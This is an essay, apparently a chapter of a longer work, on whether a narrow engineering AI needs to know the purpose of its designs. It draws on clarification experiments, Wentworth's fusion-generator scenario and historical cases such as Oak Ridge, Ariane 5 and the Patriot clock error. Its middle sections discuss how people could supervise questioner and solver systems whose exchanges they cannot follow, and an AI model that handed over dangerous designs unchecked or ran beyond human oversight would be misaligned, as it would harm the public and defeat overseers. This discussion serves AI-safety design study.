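The agents in these experiments did software and office work, so their scores are weak evidence of how often an engineering system would miss a gap. An agent can open a folder to see which file the user probably meant, but someone designing a bracket can't look inside the client's wall. A wrong file is also often easy to replace, whereas a wrong bracket may look fine until it falls, long after the client could have answered a question about it. The simulated users had the complete brief, but a real client may never have thought about the missing fact.

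The difference between gaps that stop the work and gaps that don't probably carries over to engineering, because it comes more from the structure of the task than from the subject. If so, asking questions will work well for missing loads, supports and dimensions, which the calculation requires, but poorly for risks from rust, children and thieves, unless something other than the calculation prompts the engineer to ask.

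The closest evidence from physical design is limited but consistent with this. In Yang and Wang's test of agents on 50 structural briefs, one provider's model corrected all its remaining errors when the agent could question an oracle with access to the reference facts. The agent also asked many questions about briefs that were already complete. Yang and Wang warn that perfect scores with such an oracle don't show how the system would perform with engineers. Their briefs concerned mechanical facts, such as loads and which regions must stay solid, so the test could not show whether an agent would have asked about the weather.

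### The fusion generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth (2020) describes a case in which the user is the one who fails to ask. The user prompts GPT-N, an imagined later version of the language model GPT-3, to design a cheap fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, the user shares the plans online, and soon much of the world has cheap, clean power. The user never thought to ask whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered that they could, but the plans are now public and nobody can take them back.

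Of the five levels of context, the user described the purpose well but left out misuse and the wider effects. Wentworth argues that we should expect this, because people don't fully understand what they want and can't work out all the consequences of a large change. In general, a person "won't even know the right questions to ask". This matters little with a table saw, because the danger is obvious. But the main reason to build a powerful AI is to solve problems too complicated for people, and people are least likely to see the dangers of those problems.

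Wentworth also argues that it matters who has to remember the question. The AI's designers have to deal with a danger correctly only once, but if they leave it to users, every user has to get it right every time. If each of a thousand users independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of overlooking the danger, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent, and in the scenario a single user who publishes the plans is enough to cause the harm. Wentworth concludes that the more complex the problems an AI can handle, the more it needs its own model of what people want, which amounts to claim 3, at least for powerful systems.

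A critic replied in the comments that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen. Programmers already use tools that find their mistakes, and large companies delegate checking to other people. If the risk per use keeps falling fast enough, the total number of accidents can stay small even if people use the technology forever. The critic accepted that AI would eventually have to do most of this work, but thought people could handle part of it until then. This argument is persuasive for dangers that cause small accidents first, but less so when the first accident is a nuclear explosion.

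Another commenter thought the scenario was about misuse of dangerous technology, and that the remedy was to control who gets the model and the designs. Such control would suit the plan for a narrow engineering AI fairly well. Its users would be a small group with one project and no reason to publish anything, so they would not have to rely on thousands of strangers. But they would still have to think of the right questions about a machine nobody had built before, with little chance to learn from a failure.

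### Who thinks of the question

Asking seems partly circular, because a solver that knows enough to ask about rain already has much of the knowledge the question was supposed to supply. But the solver needs to know only that weather can affect steel, not where this client lives.

Some questions take hardly any knowledge to ask. If the user in Wentworth's story had routinely asked "What is the worst thing someone could do with this?", GPT-N's answer would have mentioned the bomb, since Wentworth stipulates that it had this information. The story therefore shows the danger of not routinely asking such questions more than the danger of ignorance.

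A narrow solver couldn't answer whether a device could be turned into a bomb, because its builders would have kept information about bombs out of it. People would have to put the question in physical terms, such as how much energy the device could release in a thousandth of a second if someone rearranged its parts. The solver could work on that without being told the reason for the question. But someone would first have to realize that energy is the quantity to ask about. Finding the worst rearrangement is also a hard design problem, and giving it to the solver amounts to asking it to design the weapon.

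Checklists let people who have never seen a problem benefit from the experience of those who have. Vijayvargiya and colleagues read expert notes on 112 badly incomplete reports of software faults and sorted the missing information into six categories, including error messages, expected behaviour and steps to reproduce the fault. Another 50 reports needed no new category. So a few headings can cover a mature field, and a short list for a bracket might consist of the wall, the weather, the load, the people nearby and anyone who might want to remove it.

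A list for a fusion generator would be harder to write. In the LessWrong thread *what are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, someone had proposed giving an AI the goal of building a working reactor with a limit on radiation. A critic asked whether the goal also covered toxic chemicals, waste heat, interference from the magnets and several stranger things, and could easily have listed more. The answer was to give the AI smaller jobs, such as building one power subsystem from a given set of parts, and have people check each one. These checks would catch a leaking pipe, but they might not reveal that the whole machine is easy to convert into a bomb, because each subsystem can still be harmless and do its job.

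Independent reviewers can look at the whole machine. If each has a 60 percent chance of noticing a given danger, and their chances are independent, four reviewers together will notice it more than 97 percent of the time. But people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose that one danger in five is invisible to everyone in the profession, and that each reviewer notices three quarters of the rest. Each still notices 60 percent of all dangers, but four together notice just under 80 percent, and even a hundred couldn't notice more than 80 percent. Adding someone with a different background, such as a weapons inspector or a burglar, might therefore help more than adding many more engineers.

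Reviewers also see the finished design, which is an advantage because some dangers exist only once there is a design. But if reviewers are much slower than the solver, the builders will be tempted to skip the review. Reviewers also have to understand the design, and Wentworth doubts they could when a machine is too complicated for people.

A separate system could ask the questions instead, as the interface does in Drexler's proposal. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, only to question users about software faults, and left the repairs to another model. The repair model fixed as many faults with the small model's questions as with GPT-5's, and the small model needed an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Developers can therefore train the skill of asking good questions separately from the ability to do the work. Asking more questions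 did not reliably help, because useless answers gave the repair model irrelevant material.

Using a separate agent to ask questions doesn't by itself widen the range of questions. The one in *Clarify Before You Draw* looks only for faulty dimensions, so it could ask perfect questions about the generator's casing and never ask about bombs. The model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained asks good questions partly because they rewarded it for asking about the kinds of information that had mattered in hundreds of earlier cases, and there are no such earlier cases for fusion generators.

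A commenter on Wentworth's post proposed a system that would not hand over a design until it had talked to the user and was confident that the user understood and approved of the design's consequences for society. That would have prevented the disaster in the story, at least with a well-meaning user. But such a system would have to predict what people would do with a new technology and judge what its user had understood, so it would need much of the knowledge that the builders of a narrow AI want to leave out.

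The builders could give that knowledge, such as facts about terrorists and garages, to the questioner and keep it from the solver, which would know about plasma. But the two would have to exchange many messages to discover that the generator makes a good bomb. The questioner would ask what happens if someone removes a certain part, the solver would calculate it, and the questioner would use the answer to choose its next question. People can supervise this exchange if it takes a week and they can follow the physics. If it runs to thousands of messages an hour about a machine that no person understands, the builders have in effect combined broad knowledge of people with great engineering ability, which they were trying to avoid.

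## What happened when designers did not know the use

Clients have sometimes deliberately kept engineers ignorant of what they were building. Time reported that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, took on about 125,000 people, few of whom knew what was unusual about the work. Its leaders were hiding the purpose from spies rather than from a dangerous machine, but they divided knowledge much as the plan for a narrow engineering AI does, with a few people holding the context and everyone else working from a specification. In other projects, engineers lacked the facts about use by accident, because someone took a design made for one setting and used it in another. If claim 3 is true, and solvers must work out the facts about use themselves, engineers in these positions should have done badly unless they guessed what the work was for.

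### Uranium in water

The Manhattan Project's plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. Richard Feynman recalled long after the war, in *Los Alamos From Below*, that the senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people under them knew nothing. The Army wanted to keep such information at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory designing the bomb.

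Oak Ridge also had to measure how much uranium-235 its samples contained, and kept getting this wrong despite instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. He noticed workers wheeling around a tank of uranium dissolved in water, and asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it would explode, and they were astonished.

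The Army had considered the risk of an explosion, and knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and that the plant would never hold that much. But it didn't know that water slows down neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and that slow neutrons are far more effective at this. Feynman recalled that a reaction in water takes less than a hundredth as much uranium. Such a reaction could have killed the people nearby with radiation. The Army knew the purpose of the uranium but lacked a fact about physics. Knowing the purpose may have made things worse, because it led the Army to compare the plant's stock with the amount needed for a bomb, which was the wrong quantity.

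J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had one group calculate safe amounts for solutions and another, under Feynman, for dry powder in boxes. He then sent Feynman to Oak Ridge. Feynman found the danger was greater than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had seen many boxes in one room but not the boxes against the other side of the wall, in the next room. *Searching for a response* (2019), a paper on Feynman's wartime electronics, also describes the trip.

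The staff could fix the problem fairly simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and by spacing the boxes according to certain rules. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give them only the rules. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow the rules without understanding how the process worked, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless he could explain it. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

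Feynman then explained neutrons, cadmium and spacing at a single meeting. The staff set up groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign their plants. Everything he told them belongs to the lowest of the five levels of context, physical conditions. But the colonel had reason to hesitate, because the facts needed to make the plants safe were also facts about how a bomb works. Some of the dangerous knowledge that a client wants to withhold may be ordinary physics that the solver needs.

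Feynman's view about rules is less clearly right. Lynn Conway's chip designers followed her layout rules without knowing the chemistry behind them. But her rules covered every wire they could draw. The Oak Ridge engineers were still designing new equipment, and they couldn't work out how to handle an evaporator from a rule for spacing boxes.

Understanding the physics didn't make the engineers' design complete either. When Feynman returned a few months later, they had planned a new plant in which no single stuck valve was supposed to cause a dangerous build-up. He couldn't read the blueprints, so to find out whether a certain symbol meant a valve or a window, he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that he had happened to pick a valve they had overlooked.

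### Cylinders for an unnamed purpose

The same secrecy did much less harm at Chrysler, the car maker. In a 1965 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, K. T. Keller, Chrysler's wartime president, described his first meeting with General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Groves wanted large metal cylinders, later called diffusers, for separating uranium, but he did not tell Keller what they were for. He gave their approximate sizes and explained that they would work under a strong vacuum and contain a hexafluoride gas, that another firm would supply the barriers inside them, and that the cylinders had to be solid nickel to withstand the fluorine.

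They looked to Keller much like the condensers in a power station. He recalled getting "sufficient information for what we had to do" and not wanting any more.

The nickel requirement in the brief caused the trouble. Herman Weckler, who ran Chrysler's plants, estimated from the sizes and the vacuum how thick the walls had to be, and calculated that the job would use three times the nickel available from world production. Groves had the highest priority for nickel and could have taken it from other users. Keller objected that armour plate and guns contained nickel too, and that making them without it would disrupt the rest of the war effort for about two years. He asked why Chrysler couldn't plate steel with nickel instead. His visitors answered that they had already spent $100,000 establishing that it was impossible.

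Carl Heussner, Chrysler's electrochemist, also doubted that it would work, but he managed it in about six weeks. Several outside laboratories tested and approved samples. The new method used about a thousandth of the nickel, according to the museum's *Detroit, MI*, which also quotes Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, as saying that solid nickel would have ended the project.

Keller told the engineers and workers that the cylinders had something to do with clean water for the Chinese. Giving designers a false purpose is a harder test of whether they need to know the use than giving them none, because anyone who relies on it will make the wrong choice wherever the purpose matters. Yet in the second part of *K.T. Keller's Interview*, he recalled only about two cylinders in which his staff had to hunt for a leak. Chrysler delivered more than 3,500, and the museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*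 reports that they worked until the 1980s.

This was not a perfect test, because a few of the engineers who dealt with the client began to guess the truth. The museum also writes that Chrysler's top executives knew the real nature of the project, while Keller said he worked it out over the first six or eight months. But several thousand other people machined, plated and welded the cylinders without needing to know what they were for.

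Chrysler did better than Oak Ridge because its brief included the physical facts the design depended on, which were the gas, the vacuum and the danger of corrosion. The client had also allowed for mistakes by keeping each unit at the plant in a sealed box of dry nitrogen, so that a leak would let in nitrogen instead of air.

Still, Chrysler's biggest contribution came from knowledge that Groves had not supplied. Keller knew what else the country needed nickel for, which is knowledge at the highest level of context, wider effects on the world. A solver that knew only mechanics might have designed sound solid nickel cylinders that would have used nickel the country needed elsewhere. A figure for the available nickel would have been enough to show the problem without giving any information about bombs. But the client would have had to think of including that figure, and with first claim on the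 world's nickel, it had little reason to work out how much there was.

Feynman described a case in which explaining the purpose of the work seemed to improve it greatly. At Los Alamos, young Army technicians used IBM punched-card machines to calculate what would happen when the bomb exploded. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they finished nine in three months. They worked at night without supervision and invented several of the programs.

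The group's improvement after learning the purpose of its calculations is weaker evidence than it looks. Feynman had also just replaced a supervisor who had stopped paying attention, and the group began running two or three problems through the machines at once. Their cleverest trick relied only on the structure of the calculation. A wrong number on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in each cycle, so they could recalculate a small batch around the error while the full deck kept running. Knowing the purpose helped largely because the young men were excited to be helping to win a war and worked harder, and a program doesn't need that motivation.

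### The trajectory left out of Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, although no one had withheld information from the engineers who prepared it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4.

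One part of this software aligned the sensors before launch. It calculated a number, related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, that showed how precise the alignment was. The calculation served no purpose once the rocket left the ground, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew much larger than on any earlier flight. This caused an error when the software tried to store the number as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.

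The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and turned the engine nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that had not happened. According to the board's timings, the alignment program would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

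The project partners had the trajectory of Ariane 5 but jointly agreed to leave it out of the unit's requirements and specification. In effect, an assumption carried over from Ariane 4 filled the gap. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, believing that those values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was true for Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three against trajectory data.

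A test could have caught the mistake even if none of the engineers had. The supplier could have fed the unit simulated signals for the new flight path, and it would have failed. Nobody ran this test, mainly because the specification didn't include that flight path. The team ran many simulations of the whole flight, but used a software model in place of the real unit. The board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

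Knowing why the alignment program ran during flight would also have prevented the accident. On earlier Ariane rockets, the countdown sometimes had to stop in its last few seconds. Leaving the program running let the team restart quickly instead of spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the software would match that of the earlier rockets. The rule that airplanes must be stable, which Vincenti traced to the needs of pilots, also remained after the reason for it was gone.

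This case gives some support to the claim that designers need to know why, but the reason they needed concerned a single function in a countdown. An engineer could know that reason without knowing who would buy launches or what the satellites would do.

### A clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a U.S. Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for Congress, found that the Patriot battery there never fired at the Scud because the crew had left the system on longer than anyone had planned for.

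The Army originally wanted Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. To avoid detection, each battery would move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

Its computer counted time in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be next, it had to turn that count into seconds. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, and with only 24 bits the computer lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth it counted. In 100 hours it counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error reached about a third of a second. The radar then searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky:

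| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift in the search area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours, the missile would be outside the search area. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero.

The crew knew how long their battery had been running, and the project office in Alabama knew about the error, but neither knew both. On 11 February, the office received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of running. Officials knew that the system would lose its target if the shift reached 50 percent. By simple proportion, that would take 20 hours, but they didn't do the calculation. They assumed that other crews didn't run their systems for as long as the Israelis did.

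The Army released corrected Patriot software on 16 February 1991. Five days later it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack there. An order to restart the system every eight hours would have kept the radar searching in the right place, although the battery might still have fired and missed.

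The missing fact belongs to the second level of context, users and maintainers. The only thing Patriot's designers needed to know about the enemy, Iraq, was how fast its missiles flew. They knew the intended use well, but the Army changed it years later, so understanding the original use better would not have saved anyone.

The crew needed a statement of the system's limits. The Ariane board similarly held that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limitations, and that one for the inertial unit would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory. A solver can often work out such limits without knowing the use. For example, a program with no information about the deployment in Saudi Arabia could use the error per tenth of a second, the speed of the target and the size of the search area to calculate that Patriot needs a restart within 20 hours. Someone else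 then has to compare that limit with how crews actually use the system.

### An antenna for a changed orbit

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission went well although the program that designed one of its antennas had no information about the mission. The mission's three satellites, each about half a metre across, were to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that scores a population of designs, keeps the better ones and varies them to produce the next generation. Each design was a set of instructions for building a wire antenna, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. A simulator calculated how each antenna would perform, and a formula turned the results into a score.

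People had reduced the mission to a few numerical requirements. The antenna had to fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide, weigh less than 165 grams, and work at two radio frequencies. At every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The first design met them all.

The orbit changed while that antenna was in flight tests. Carlisle, Webb and Slavin write that NASA had replanned the mission to launch on its own Pegasus XL rocket into an elliptical polar orbit. The satellites would now fly much closer to the Earth, so the antenna also had to send a usable signal, about a third as strong as the ideal antenna's, at angles from 0 to 40 degrees.

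Linden and colleagues changed the score to cover the new angles. The first antenna had four identical arms, and this symmetry left no signal along the axis, so they set the program to build antennas with one arm. They ruled out branching wires because branches had been hard to make precisely enough. They also added a penalty for signals that varied around the axis, because each satellite would spin about 40 times a minute.

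The program then produced a new antenna in less than a month, and the antenna flew on 22 March 2006. Each satellite carried two antennas. In tests on a model of the satellite, two of a contractor's conventionally designed antennas were 38 percent efficient together, one conventional and one evolved antenna were 80 percent efficient, and two evolved antennas were 93 percent efficient. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) reports that the evolved antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

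In this case, the program did excellent work from the specification alone, while people supplied everything about the use. If they had forgotten to change the number of arms, the program would have found no acceptable antenna, and they would have noticed. But if they had forgotten to account for the satellite's spin, the program could have delivered an antenna that met every stated requirement but whose signal rose and fell as the satellite turned, once every second and a half. They avoided this mistake because they knew both antennas and the mission.

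The people who described the antenna to the program gave it only a few facts, all of them physical. An antenna is easy to describe to a program that has no other information, because it exchanges signals with equipment whose position and behaviour people can predict.

### How short the briefing could have been

In each case, we can ask what the designers or operators would have had to hear:

| Case | A briefing that would have been enough | Level of context |
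|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | How neutrons behave in water, and how far apart to keep the uranium | Physical conditions |
| Chrysler | Sizes, vacuum, gas, and how much nickel there was | Physical conditions, plus one figure about the wider economy |
| Ariane 5 | The new trajectory, or the reason for the old alignment feature | Physical conditions |
| Patriot | To the designers, that crews leave it on for days; or to the crews, that it fails after 20 hours | Users and maintainers |
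| Space Technology 5 | Angles, frequencies, size, spin, and what the workshop could make | Physical conditions |

Most of these would fit on a page, and none includes the client's purpose. This counts against the strong view that every design decision depends on the use, at least if the use includes the client's ultimate goal. The evidence supports a weaker view, since a wrong or missing fact about operating conditions destroyed a rocket and left a barracks undefended.

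The briefings look short partly because we now know which facts mattered. Before the launch, Ariane 5's faster gain in horizontal velocity was one of many differences from Ariane 4, and someone had to realise that it mattered to a number in an alignment program. That would not have required much knowledge of the world, since the engineers had already narrowed the danger to seven variables and only had to compare each with the trajectory. The problem at Oak Ridge was harder, because the Army didn't know enough physics to write the right briefing and the workers couldn't have asked for it. The danger was discovered only because Segrè, who was there for another reason, knew enough to be alarmed by a tank of green water.

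### Failures that people write about

These five cases aren't a random sample, because people investigate exploding rockets and rarely write about a pump that worked. OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for technical information, mentions thousands of equipment orders placed with outside firms for the Oak Ridge plant that used Chrysler's cylinders. Suppose there were 5,000 orders, and one in a hundred was made badly because the supplier didn't know the use. That gives 50 failures and 4,950 successes. If historians describe half of the failures and one success in a thousand, readers will find 25 failures and about five successes. They might conclude that not knowing the use ruins five jobs in six, when in this example it ruined one in a hundred.

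The bias can also run the other way, toward leaving out failures. Much of the Chrysler story comes from the company's president and a museum devoted to the subject, and neither had much reason to dwell on parts that failed. Failures in a secret project can also go unreported.

Some designs succeeded because somebody who knew the use filled a gap before it did any harm, so their success doesn't show that designers can do without that knowledge. The Ariane board remarked that reviews in a programme of that size deal successfully with "literally thousands" of problems and potential failures, and many of the reviewers must have known a great deal about rockets. On a smaller scale, Feynman recalls that the builders at Los Alamos had finished the theatre, which they understood, but not the laboratories, because nobody had told them how many gas and water pipes to put in. The physicist Robert Wilson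 went there, decided on the spot and told them to start. If he had been unable to go, the gap might have delayed the work by weeks.

GAO also reviewed software across the US military and found recurring problems in defining what a system should do, now and in the future. Some requirements were vague. Others changed, and some systems were too inflexible to adapt. Testers sometimes used inaccurate models or never tested the whole system together, as happened with Ariane 5's inertial unit. GAO found management problems too, and did not separate the damage done by each cause. Its review therefore shows that problems with requirements are common, but not how often knowing more about a system's use would have prevented them.

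The cases also barely test the upper levels of context, because no opponent in them looked for the design's weak point. Even at Dhahran, the Iraqis were not exploiting the clock error. If they had learned about it, they could have waited to fire until a battery had been running for 20 hours, and the Army would then have had to consider what the Iraqis knew as well as how fast their missiles flew.
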